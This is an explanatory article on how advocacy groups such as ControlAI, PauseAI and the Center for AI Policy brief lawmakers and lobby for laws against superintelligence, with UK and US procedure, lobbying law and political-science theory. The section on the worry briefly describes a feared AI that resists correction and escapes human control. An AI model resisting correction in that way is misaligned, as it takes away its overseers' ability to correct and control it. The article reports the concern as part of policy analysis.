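# Lobbying, briefings and coalition-building to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI

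## What is direct institutional engagement, and what can a lawmaker do in response?

Direct institutional engagement means openly informing lawmakers, governments, the media and civil society of a risk and asking them to act on it. Several groups that fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have taken it up since 2023. In a simple case, an advocate with no contacts in the British Parliament emails a member, gets no reply, and emails again until the member offers 45 minutes. Two people from a campaign group bring newspaper articles and a warning about AI signed by well-known people. They explain what worries the signatories, answer questions the member might feel silly asking elsewhere, and ask the member to sign a public statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes more than 70 such meetings, held for the campaign group ControlAI,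 after which about one in three lawmakers signed.

### The parts of the strategy

The meeting is a briefing, in which an advocate explains an issue to a lawmaker or a staffer (someone who works for a lawmaker or a legislature). It usually ends with the "ask", the specific thing the advocate wants the lawmaker to do.

When an advocate's request concerns particular legislation, the advocate is lobbying for a bill. Some advocates write the text themselves. ControlAI drafted the bill against superintelligent AI that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

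Coalition-building means bringing in other people who want the same thing. It can be as simple as taking several people from different backgrounds and organisations to the same meeting, so that the office sees more than one worried constituent. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, recommends this in its *US Lobbying Guide*. Press work means getting the issue into the news, and the coverage is also useful in meetings. García Martínez takes recent articles into Parliament, and lawmakers often ask to keep them. ControlAI's own version of the strategy, the *Direct Institutional Plan* of March 2025, also recommends approaching civil servants and the executive branch.

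The line between direct engagement and related activities is blurry, and one group may do both. PauseAI also organises protests, which put pressure on politicians without meeting them. Researchers study the risk and possible remedies, but their papers seldom reach lawmakers unless someone brings them. In a follow-up post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez argues that overstretched offices have no time to find and decode technical papers. The post cites a May 2025 estimate by the pseudonymous writer Mass_Driver that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

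Briefings are a way to persuade lawmakers already in office, while election spending is used to influence who gets elected. In the United States, much of that spending goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Another approach is to place experts on government staff. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, the computer scientist Serena Booth recounts advising Democrats on the Senate banking committee through a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Such an adviser works for the lawmakers, whereas an advocate giving a briefing works for a cause and should make that clear.

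### The worry, and the sentence advocates quote

Fear of a catastrophe from advanced AI starts with how developers make it. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they make a modern AI system by training a network on huge volumes of data, and nobody can fully explain why the result behaves as it does. People who expect a catastrophe argue that if companies used similar methods to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its makers could not be sure beforehand what it would pursue. They also argue that a system better than people at planning and hacking could resist correction, which could end in mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control. If AI also takes over the work of improving AI, people may have little time to notice a mistake. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised this last possibility in December 2026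 in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, warning of a "dangerous tipping point". The government's AI Security Institute described itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The document that advocates cite most is a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The Center published it on 30 May 2023, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories in *Statement on AI Risk* opens with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. It also includes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with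 Bill Gates and a sitting US congressman, Ted Lieu. The organisers wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts take them seriously. They confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The sentence contains no probability, no account of how extinction would come about, and no policy. That is probably why so many people who disagree about the rest could sign it. An advocate can use it to show a lawmaker that serious people are worried, but still has to say what law would help.

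Others doubt the warnings altogether. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and some lawmakers tell García Martínez that technology executives are talking up their product to attract investors. The reply is that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a decent answer to the charge of bad faith, but sincere experts can still be wrong in their forecasts.

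### What a lawmaker can do

One lawmaker interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A lawmaker who is persuaded has several options, and some take far more effort than others.

The easiest response is to sign a statement. ControlAI's British statement recalls the 2023 warning, declares that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI. Signing takes no parliamentary time and commits nobody to a vote. The risk is to a lawmaker's reputation, and it seemed serious at first. The staffers and MPs who saw the text early on predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026.

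A question to the government takes a little more effort than a signature but, unlike a signature, it gets an official answer on the record. On 20 February 2026 a member of the Commons asked how the science and technology department defines loss of control over AI, and whether other departments share the definition. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied 13 days later that many experts take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an exchange from the previous autumn, when a peer asked about powers over superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about such systems, but that the government should take the prospect seriously. Neither answer committed the government to anything, but a lawmaker can quote both to ministers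 later.

A lawmaker who wants a debate has to secure time in the chamber and needs colleagues to attend. Lord Hunt secured a debate in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 with a question about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and he thanked ControlAI while speaking. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) shows that lawmakers in a debate can add their own arguments to those in a briefing. One speaker returned to Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, whose 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos helped set a standard around the world before research had reached that limit.

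Tabling an amendment means proposing a change to a bill already before the legislature. The advantage is that someone else, normally the government, has already secured legislative time for the bill. Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* sets out the proposal. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed it, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch.

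Introducing a bill takes drafting, allies and a willingness to become the public face of the cause. A smaller step for a member of Congress is to cosponsor a colleague's bill, which means adding their name to show support. PauseAI's sample meeting script ends with a request to cosponsor. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US ban on superintelligence, so American advocates have something specific to ask for.

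Voting carries the most political risk for a lawmaker, because a vote can make law and can set them against their party, donors or constituents. It is also the action they are least likely to have to take, since most bills never reach a vote.

### Who controls the agenda

In the House of Commons, government business has precedence at every sitting, with a few exceptions, and ministers introduce almost all legislation. Lawmakers who are not ministers may introduce private members' bills, for which the Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session, or about 65 hours. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes three ways to introduce one. Twenty MPs are chosen by lottery at the start of the session, and their ballot bills get priority on the Fridays. Others use the ten minute rule, which lets them give a short speech at a busy hour but puts their bills far down the queue. Any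 MP can also present a bill without a speech.

Few private members' bills become law, and their chances vary greatly by route. The Institute for Government, in *Private members' bills*, counts 2,516 such bills between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 became law. Based on the Hansard Society's figures for 2010 to 2019, nearly a third of ballot bills passed (45 of 140), compared with less than one in a hundred ten minute rule bills (five of about 550).

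Hardly any private members' bills lose a vote. Most that fail run out of time, so a government that dislikes one rarely has to argue against it. Speeches on a Friday have no time limit, and one or two opponents can keep talking until business stops at 2.30pm. To cut them off, supporters need 100 MPs present on a day when most are in their constituencies. A bill that the House has not reached by 2.30pm can go forward only if nobody objects, and the objection often comes from the government. If a bill would cost money, only a minister can move the resolution that lets a committee consider its clauses.

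Sobel's bill used the ten minute rule, and UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it for Tuesday 8 September. That day, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principle, was scheduled for Friday 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of going much further.

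Ruth Dixon of Oxford University and Anne-Marie Griffiths of the Commons office that handles bills (2024) distinguish "functional" bills, which are meant to become law, from "expressive" ones. They find that Westminster's procedures tend to favour expressive bills, while those of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland favour bills that can pass. An expressive bill can still have consequences. In 2018 a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill against upskirting, and the government then introduced its own. Private members' bills also legalised abortion in Great Britain and decriminalised homosexuality in England and Wales, though both date from 1967. An advocate whose ally brings a ten minute rule bill gains a prominent speech and some pressure on ministers, and would be unwise to count on more.

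In the US Congress, the majority party controls the agenda. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages a bill goes through. Any member can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, so the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, a session where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. In the House, majority leaders then decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, opponents can delay a bill by prolonging debate, and ending the debate usually takes three-fifths of senators. Both chambers must agree on identical text, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

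So a signature from a committee chair or a British minister is much more useful to someone who wants a law than one from a backbencher. Counting supporters without considering which offices they hold can make a campaign look closer to legislation than it is.

### What staffers do

An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García Martínez found that hardly anyone in these offices could spend much time on AI. This makes a briefing useful to them, and a ready-drafted bill even more useful. Even MPs drawn in the top ten of the ballot get only £200 towards drafting, a sum fixed in 1971, although parliamentary officials help with the text.

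British advocates mostly meet lawmakers themselves. Of García Martínez's first 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians. American advocates can expect to meet staff instead. PauseAI tells volunteers to plan for about 30 minutes with one or more aides, who may specialise in technology policy and will probably promise to get back to them about their request. The aides then decide how much of the conversation to pass on to the lawmaker. PauseAI recommends the Washington office over the local one, because policy staff work in Washington and local staff mostly handle constituents' cases.

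### The law on lobbying by non-profits

Under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities, a test that Political Law Briefing (2026) calls vague. It may not take part in election campaigns at all. The IRS, the US tax authority, considers all the circumstances, including the hours worked by both volunteers and paid staff. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption.

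Most charities can choose a clearer test based on spending alone, which the IRS sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that, and 5% of the remainder, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling. A charity that exceeds its limit in a year owes a 25% tax on the excess, and one that exceeds it heavily over four years can lose its tax exemption. General education about AI does not normally count as lobbying, but asking a lawmaker's office to cosponsor a bill does.

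Groups that want to lobby without a limit can instead organise under section 501(c)(4), where lobbying may be their sole or primary activity, according to the IRS. Their donors, though, generally cannot deduct gifts from tax.

The UK's Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 created a register of consultant lobbyists, for firms and individuals who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It does not cover employees who lobby for their own organisation, or approaches to backbench MPs, so a ControlAI adviser who emails a backbencher about superintelligence does not have to register.

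## Why might informing lawmakers change what governments do?

A briefing reduces the risk only if the lawmaker believes it and acts on it, and enough colleagues, ministers and foreign governments then do the same. ControlAI has published its account of how this is supposed to happen, so outsiders can check each step of the reasoning.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

The Direct Institutional Plan is to first design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading up to it, and then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process and convince them to take a position on those policies. Anyone can carry out the plan in any country without joining ControlAI. ControlAI's *How to Help* offers a template email and a generic policy brief that people in countries without a ControlAI campaign can send to their representatives.

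The policies come from *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan for dealing with extinction risk. It has three phases: national laws that should stop anyone building superintelligence for 20 years, international institutions that keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states, and then research into AI that people can control. For immediate use, ControlAI proposes four national measures:

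- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking
- a duty on companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities
- a licensing system for advanced AI development

The blogger starship006 (2024) lists the conditions that *A Narrow Path* is meant to secure, including "no AIs improving AIs" and a cap on general intelligence. The blogger thinks these conditions would require fairly large sacrifices and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular.

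ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues for going to lawmakers on the grounds that other plans leave the hardest part to someone else. An organisation that tests AI systems can find and report dangerous behaviour, but the company may carry on regardless. Placing trusted people in AI companies and governments does not scale, because there are only so many influential jobs, and it leaves the public out. If the DIP succeeded, countries would ban superintelligence and an international agreement would enforce the bans. Asking what a plan would achieve if it succeeded is useful for finding gaps in it, but less useful for choosing between plans, because a plan that would solve the whole problem may also be very unlikely to work.

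### From one meeting to a treaty

The case for informing lawmakers starts from the claim that they don't know about the risk. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, argues that countries will not commit money or diplomatic influence to a danger their leaders have barely heard of. Alfour (2026), who came up with the DIP, makes the same diagnosis in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. This reasoning holds only if lawmakers are inactive because of this ignorance. If they have heard the argument and were not persuaded, hearing it again may not help much.

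Lawmakers who are convinced then have to say so in public, and the damage to their reputation has to be bearable. After that, their support has to lead to a law. Andrea writes that legislation becomes possible "with sufficient buy-in", which leaves open how much is sufficient and from whom. Support from a hundred backbenchers isn't enough if the government refuses to find time for the bill.

A national ban also reaches only the companies within that nation's power. If Britain banned superintelligence, an American or Chinese company could keep developing it. So the plan needs a critical mass of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. Andrea expects such a coalition to use inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring, as governments have done against nuclear proliferation. Which countries join matters, because without those that host the leading companies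 and chips, the coalition would have to pressure them from outside.

Finally, countries have to keep to the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, a plan for reaching it in stages, and methods for locating existing AI chips so that inspectors can monitor them. According to the paper, the deal's drawbacks are that it would give up some beneficial AI and the American lead in the technology, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

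International agreements on AI also need someone to punish cheats. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines another proposed deal, in which members could destroy the computing power of any country that broke the rules. Nuclear deterrence works because the United States expects Russia to hit back. By the same logic, if China cheated, the United States might not attack its data centres for fear of losing its own, leaving the deal unenforced. Sanctions are a milder punishment, but members would still have to impose them even when doing so was expensive.

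A plan with many steps can easily fail even when each step looks likely to succeed. If there are five steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the ones before it have, the whole plan succeeds about one time in three. At 50% per step, it succeeds about 3% of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and this calculation leaves out partial successes, such as a licensing law that makes one country's companies more careful even though no treaty follows. Still, it shows why a high rate of signatures in one parliament isn't enough to tell whether the plan will work.

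### Why should a lawmaker believe an advocate?

Political scientists disagree about what lobbying does, and their theories imply quite different things about briefing a lawmaker who has no view yet.

The most intuitive theory is that lobbying gives lawmakers information that changes their beliefs. But an advocate can say "this is extremely dangerous" just as easily whether or not it is true, and the lawmaker usually can't check. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a well-informed sender can tell an uninformed receiver when the two want somewhat different things. Because the sender has a reason to exaggerate and the receiver knows it, the sender can credibly convey only a rough range in which the truth lies.

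Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, applied the idea to legislatures. In their example, an agriculture committee knows how much farmers will earn without subsidies and wants farm incomes to be higher than the rest of the chamber does. If the committee reported earnings truthfully, the chamber would top up incomes only to the level the chamber prefers, so the committee is tempted to understate earnings. The chamber knows this, so when the committee proposes large subsidies, the chamber concludes only that earnings lie somewhere in a wide range. A proposal for small subsidies is more informative because it runs against the committee's known leanings.

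The same arithmetic works for a warning about AI. Suppose the true danger lies between 0 and 1, and the lawmaker starts out thinking every value equally likely. The lawmaker wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the advocate always wants them stricter by a fixed gap, say 0.1. The advocate can then credibly send just two messages, that the danger is below 0.3 or that it is above 0.3. The lawmaker responds with the midpoint of the range, so the rules end up at 0.15 or 0.65. The dividing line falls at 0.3 because, when the danger is exactly 0.3, the advocate wants rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the line were anywhere else, the advocate would sometimes gain by sending the wrong message, and the lawmaker would stop believing the advocate.

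As the gap grows, the line moves towards zero, and it disappears once the gap reaches 0.25. The lawmaker then learns nothing from the advocate, however much the advocate knows. So a lawmaker learns nothing about the danger from a group's request for a ban if the group would ask for one at any level of danger.

On this theory, lawmakers with no view are a promising audience because a credible briefing could greatly change the beliefs of someone who holds them weakly. Controlled experiments can test this prediction. But the briefing has to come from someone whose goals are close to the lawmaker's, and lawmakers might not see a campaign to prohibit superintelligence that way.

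The gap in the model is a difference in what the advocate and the lawmaker want, given the same facts. But an advocate who wants a ban because superintelligence might kill everyone may want exactly what the lawmaker wants, and disagree only about how likely the deaths are. The lawmaker then has no good reason to discount the warning. Unfortunately, an advocate with extreme preferences can give the same briefing word for word, so the lawmaker can't tell the two apart from the briefing alone.

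Lawmakers can check some of what they hear in a briefing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify what they say. A staffer can quickly confirm that Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2023 extinction statement, but not that he is right. AI executives signed it too. People selling a product would be expected to play down its dangers, so the executives' warnings ought to carry extra weight, unless the lawmaker suspects that the danger is part of the sales pitch.

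### Lobbying as free labour

Researchers have found for decades that lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them and seldom approach undecided ones. This is hard to explain if lobbying works mainly by changing minds. Trading campaign money for votes doesn't explain lobbying well either. One careful analysis of the 1985 US farm bill implied that farm groups were buying votes with about $180 in extra contributions, which is an implausibly low price.

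Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offer a simpler explanation. Lawmakers care about many more issues than they and their staffs have time for, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. So the lobbyist does some of a friendly lawmaker's work for free, such as writing a policy analysis, drafting an amendment, or compiling a list of wavering colleagues. This helps the lawmaker get more done without changing the lawmaker's opinions.

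Some forms of help benefit the lobbyist's cause more than others. If a lobbyist writes notes for a speech the lawmaker was going to give anyway, the lawmaker saves an afternoon but may spend most of it on something else. Hall and Deardorff think a better comparison is a matching grant, where the recipient has to put in resources too. When a lobbyist suggests a good amendment, the lawmaker has to take a staffer off other work to develop it, so effort shifts towards the lobbyist's issue.

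This theory fits a lot of what AI campaigners do. Drafting Alex Sobel's bill, for example, was a subsidy in this sense. The theory also explains why a small non-profit with no money for candidates and no bloc of voters can get access to lawmakers, because its labour is useful to them. And it suggests prioritising allies who can advance legislation, such as committee leaders, over equally sympathetic members who can't.

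The theory is discouraging, though, about briefing lawmakers who have no view. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to approach uncommitted lawmakers rarely, and expect such meetings not to make those lawmakers more active. A lobbyist can't tell whether helping them will advance the cause or be wasted. They make an exception when a lawmaker's preference is weak, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. A typical first briefing on superintelligence meets only the first condition, because no vote is coming.

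The theory may need adjusting for a new issue. A lobbyist working on farm subsidies can look up who is on which side, but many lawmakers have no record on superintelligence, so a first meeting may be the easiest way to find out who the allies are. The early British result, in which about one in three briefed lawmakers signed, could therefore mean that the briefings persuaded those lawmakers or that they found the ones who were already inclined to agree. In the second case, ControlAI would mostly learn from a signature whose office to help next.

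### Getting the issue onto the agenda

Lawmakers can also agree that a problem is serious but never act on it. Agenda-setting accounts of lobbying focus on which problems lawmakers spend time on and how they define them. On this view, a campaign succeeds when lawmakers start asking ministers about superintelligence and treating it as a national security issue, even if none of them has changed position.

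Alfour argues that people who have never heard of superintelligence need to be informed rather than persuaded, because they have no objection to overcome. Most AI policy organisations, in Alfour's view, act as though persuasion were the bottleneck, so they worry about looking respectable and staying within the range of acceptable opinion.

An agenda-setting account predicts that a briefing will have its largest effect on lawmakers who have never thought about AI, but it is much less clear about the direction of that effect. Hall and Deardorff call the study of framing promising, but note that it can't yet explain why opponents couldn't counter a given frame with one of their own. A lawmaker new to the subject might leave a briefing convinced that AI is hugely important and conclude that the country needs more data centres. This is one reason to end a meeting with a specific request.

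### Ten lawmakers and one missing signature

ControlAI also argues that a lawmaker who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet because colleagues might find the subject ridiculous. If the colleagues are all worried too, everyone stays silent needlessly. A published list of signatories helps to create the common knowledge they lack, in which people know something, know that others know it, and so on. Andrea expects that the more people know that others know, "the faster things can compound".

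A small example shows how this could work, and how it could fail. Suppose each of ten lawmakers will sign once a certain number of others have. Anna will sign before anyone else does, so her threshold is 0. Ben's is 1, Carol's is 2, and so on up to the tenth lawmaker, whose threshold is 9. Anna signs, which leads Ben to sign, then Carol, until all ten have signed.

If Ben were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the list would stop at Anna's signature instead of reaching ten, even though the other nine lawmakers were the same as before. Ben and Carol would each be waiting for a second name, and everybody else would be waiting for more. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 about crowds deciding whether to riot.

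| | Lawmakers' thresholds | Final signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken sequence | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Nobody with threshold 1 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Nobody with threshold 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |

The second row is also the strongest argument for persistent briefing. If an advocate persuades Ben to sign early, the list has two names, Carol joins, and the rest follow, so one good meeting produces nine signatures. In the third row, the campaign gains supporters steadily until half the group has signed, then stops. Its first five signatures look just like those of the campaign that gets everyone, so early momentum is not a reliable sign that a campaign will win over the whole group.

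The list has to be public for this to work, because Ben wouldn't otherwise learn that Anna had signed. But a public list can also reveal weak support if it has only one name on it for months. Real thresholds also depend on more than the number of signatures. A Conservative may care more about one senior Conservative's signature than about ten from Labour, and an opposing campaign could raise everyone's threshold.

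The tenth signature is also weaker evidence of commitment than the first. Anna signed because of what she believes about AI, while the tenth lawmaker signed because nine colleagues had, and might drop the issue just as easily if those colleagues did. So a cascade can give a campaign numbers quickly without giving it many people who would fight for a bill. Checking whether sign-ups at Westminster sped up as the list grew would require the campaign's records, which *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares with those of eight other British campaigns.

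### Too many researchers?

If lawmakers' lack of awareness is the main obstacle, people who could brief them should perhaps do that instead of writing papers. Mass_Driver, a former insider at the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, makes this case in a series of posts called *An Activist View of AI Governance*. Mass_Driver used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 56 advocates, or roughly one advocate for every ten members of Congress. The estimate of three researchers to one advocate is rounded down from this count.

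The argument is that support work makes other people more productive, so its value depends on how many people use it. A surveyor can lay out plots for a thousand builders, but five surveyors supporting a single builder won't get many houses built. In Mass_Driver's scheme, lawmakers and regulators act directly on AI companies' incentives. Advocates are one step away from them, people drafting bills two, commentators on policy ideas three, and writers of general overviews four. Work at each step is useful only if there are enough people one step closer to use it.

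Researchers also meet policymakers, which the count ignores. When Mass_Driver assumed that they all spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, the ratio fell only to about 180 to 65. A more serious concern is that Mass_Driver was raising money for an advocacy group at the time, and asked for donations to it in the first post of the series. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show what the ratio should be, because every advocate in the world can use the same paper, while an advocate can attend only one meeting at a time.

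Others reply that the two jobs need different people. García Martínez disagrees, reporting that colleagues at ControlAI with technical training brief lawmakers very well. García Martínez cares more, though, about funding advocacy than about hitting a particular ratio. Some sceptics say the people who matter already know about the risk, but Mass_Driver's meetings suggest many don't know much. In late 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and a few months later the director of one district office wanted materials explaining what a data centre is.

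Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement is short of ordinary people. It says researchers, executives and policymakers discussed AI safety behind closed doors for years, while politicians respond to what they think their constituents want. Hiring more professional advocates to hold private meetings wouldn't fix this shortage.

The deepest disagreement is over whether anyone knows which policies to ask for. Mass_Driver thinks almost any AI governance policy would be a major improvement on the present course, so there is little reason to wait for further research. That follows if the present course probably ends in catastrophe. For someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely, a badly designed law could easily do more harm than good, and another year of research might be worth the delay.

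## Who has tried it since 2023, and where?

People worried about catastrophe from AI came to lobbying late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000 and studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. By the end of 2023, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was advising US senators on how to track computer chips.

### The Senate asks about doomsday

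Individual advocates had met congressional staffers earlier in 2023, but in December the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a meeting on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was part of the AI Insight Forums, his series of meetings with experts.

Bourgon (2023) told senators in a written statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, that developers would probably soon build AI that beats humans at most cognitive tasks. Bourgon argued that progress would not stop there, because machines that learn a task, such as chess, tend to overtake people at it quickly and for good. Bourgon considered human extinction the most likely result of building such a system, because nobody understood these systems well enough to direct them, but added that the AI of 2023 posed no such threat.

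Bourgon wanted a new federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. Until it existed, Bourgon wanted companies to be required to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute, which would be able to halt development in an emergency. A recent executive order already required companies to report their test results, but didn't clearly require them to run any tests, so a company could avoid reporting a dangerous capability by not testing for it. Bourgon also proposed a registry recording where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and what they are for.

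MIRI's largest request to senators was for an international coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out. This was close to a ban on superintelligence, and MIRI asked for it more than a year before ControlAI published the Direct Institutional Plan.

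### The Center for AI Policy

A single statement to a forum is easy to forget, and offices need repeated contact, which the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to provide. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said its mission was to "directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation". He wrote *An Activist View of AI Governance* under the name Mass_Driver.

CAIP's main proposal was a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate advanced AI. The proposed law would also cover hardware security, legal liability for harm and emergency powers for the government. CAIP knew this was ambitious, so each year it also published a plan of smaller measures that were more likely to pass. The 2025 plan covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning for advanced models, and CAIP drafted a model bill for each.

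In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (AIS means AI safety), a former CAIP employee reports that the group held more than 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, or about four a week. It also held eight briefings in Congress that reached over 150 staffers, and a demonstration day where researchers showed staffers and Congressman Bill Foster some of the dangers of AI.

The former employee says "we don't really know" whether this work had any impact. The licensing law made no progress. The best evidence of impact is three cases in which an office accepted CAIP's edits to a draft bill. One edit widened the powers of a safety office, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed as a candidate,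 later wrote to AI executives about their security promises in words that resembled CAIP's candidate survey.

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Green-Lowe had appealed for donations with 30 days left, saying that traditional donors had turned the group down and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. People who knew the funders gave the former employee other reasons: CAIP had hired too quickly, leaving it with people in the wrong jobs and too little technical expertise; its staff disagreed about strategy; and two members of the founding team left early.

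Both explanations are probably partly right. The former employee estimates that 2.5% of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year, though the true share could be from 1% to 15%. Some of the reasons are legal. For example, many foundations and corporate matching schemes can't give to a 501(c)(4) group.

Funders also fear that clumsy advocates could make AI a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. On partisanship, the former employee replies that AI was becoming a political issue anyway and that CAIP deliberately courted both parties. The fear of locking in a bad law is reasonable, since Congress has historically repealed an average of less than one law in full per two-year term. Advocates can reduce this danger by asking for an expiry date in the bill.

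### Who lobbies in Washington now

Many groups remain now that CAIP is gone, and most of them ask for less than it did. The table draws on the same post, which covers the groups as of September 2025. Several of them talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

| Organisation | Aim | Method | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | To be Washington's one-stop shop for AI policy, covering present harms as well as catastrophic ones | Lobbying by experienced policy staff, with research done in-house; the largest team | A large grant from the foundation Good Ventures, on the advice of the funder Open Philanthropy |
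| Future of Life Institute | To reduce risks across a wide range of AI topics | Advocacy and joint events with other groups | A very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | To address AI as a matter of national security | Lobbying for chips that report their location and for stronger export enforcement | The Survival and Flourishing Fund |
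| Encode | To address a broad set of risks | Work on the annual defence bill and state bills, with some grassroots organising | The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AI Policy Network | To bring the risks of AGI and superintelligence into mainstream national security debate | Lobbying Congress since early 2024 | Seeking donors |
| Secure AI Project | To pass AI safety laws in the states | Developing bills with state legislators | Seeking donors |
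| PauseAI US | A global treaty banning AGI and superintelligence until people can control them | More than 15 local groups, and over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers | Seeking donors |

This field depends on a few donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP and two of the groups in the table, and the Future of Life Institute both lobbies and funds another lobby group. If one of these donors stopped giving, several organisations could lose funding at once. Only PauseAI US asks for a ban, and the former CAIP employee complains that after CAIP closed, no group was drafting a law strong enough to greatly reduce the risk. That changed the following year, when ControlAI took its own bill to Congress.

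### Quiet advisers and open campaigners

These groups also disagree about how public their advocacy should be. Quiet advisers try to be useful to people in power by offering expertise and working on policies that officials already have reasons to like, such as stopping chip smuggling. They seldom publish a list of whom they met. Some place experts in government through fellowships, which is how Serena Booth came to the Senate banking committee. Of the groups in the table, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the AI Policy Network seem closest to this approach, though Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network's lobbying, also speaks openly about superintelligence in hearings and on Fox News.

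Open campaigners such as ControlAI and PauseAI say "extinction" in the first meeting and want the lawmaker to say it in public. García Martínez calls a public stance a tangible and verifiable signal that the lawmaker has understood the problem. Outsiders can also check the campaign's claims by reading the list of signatures.

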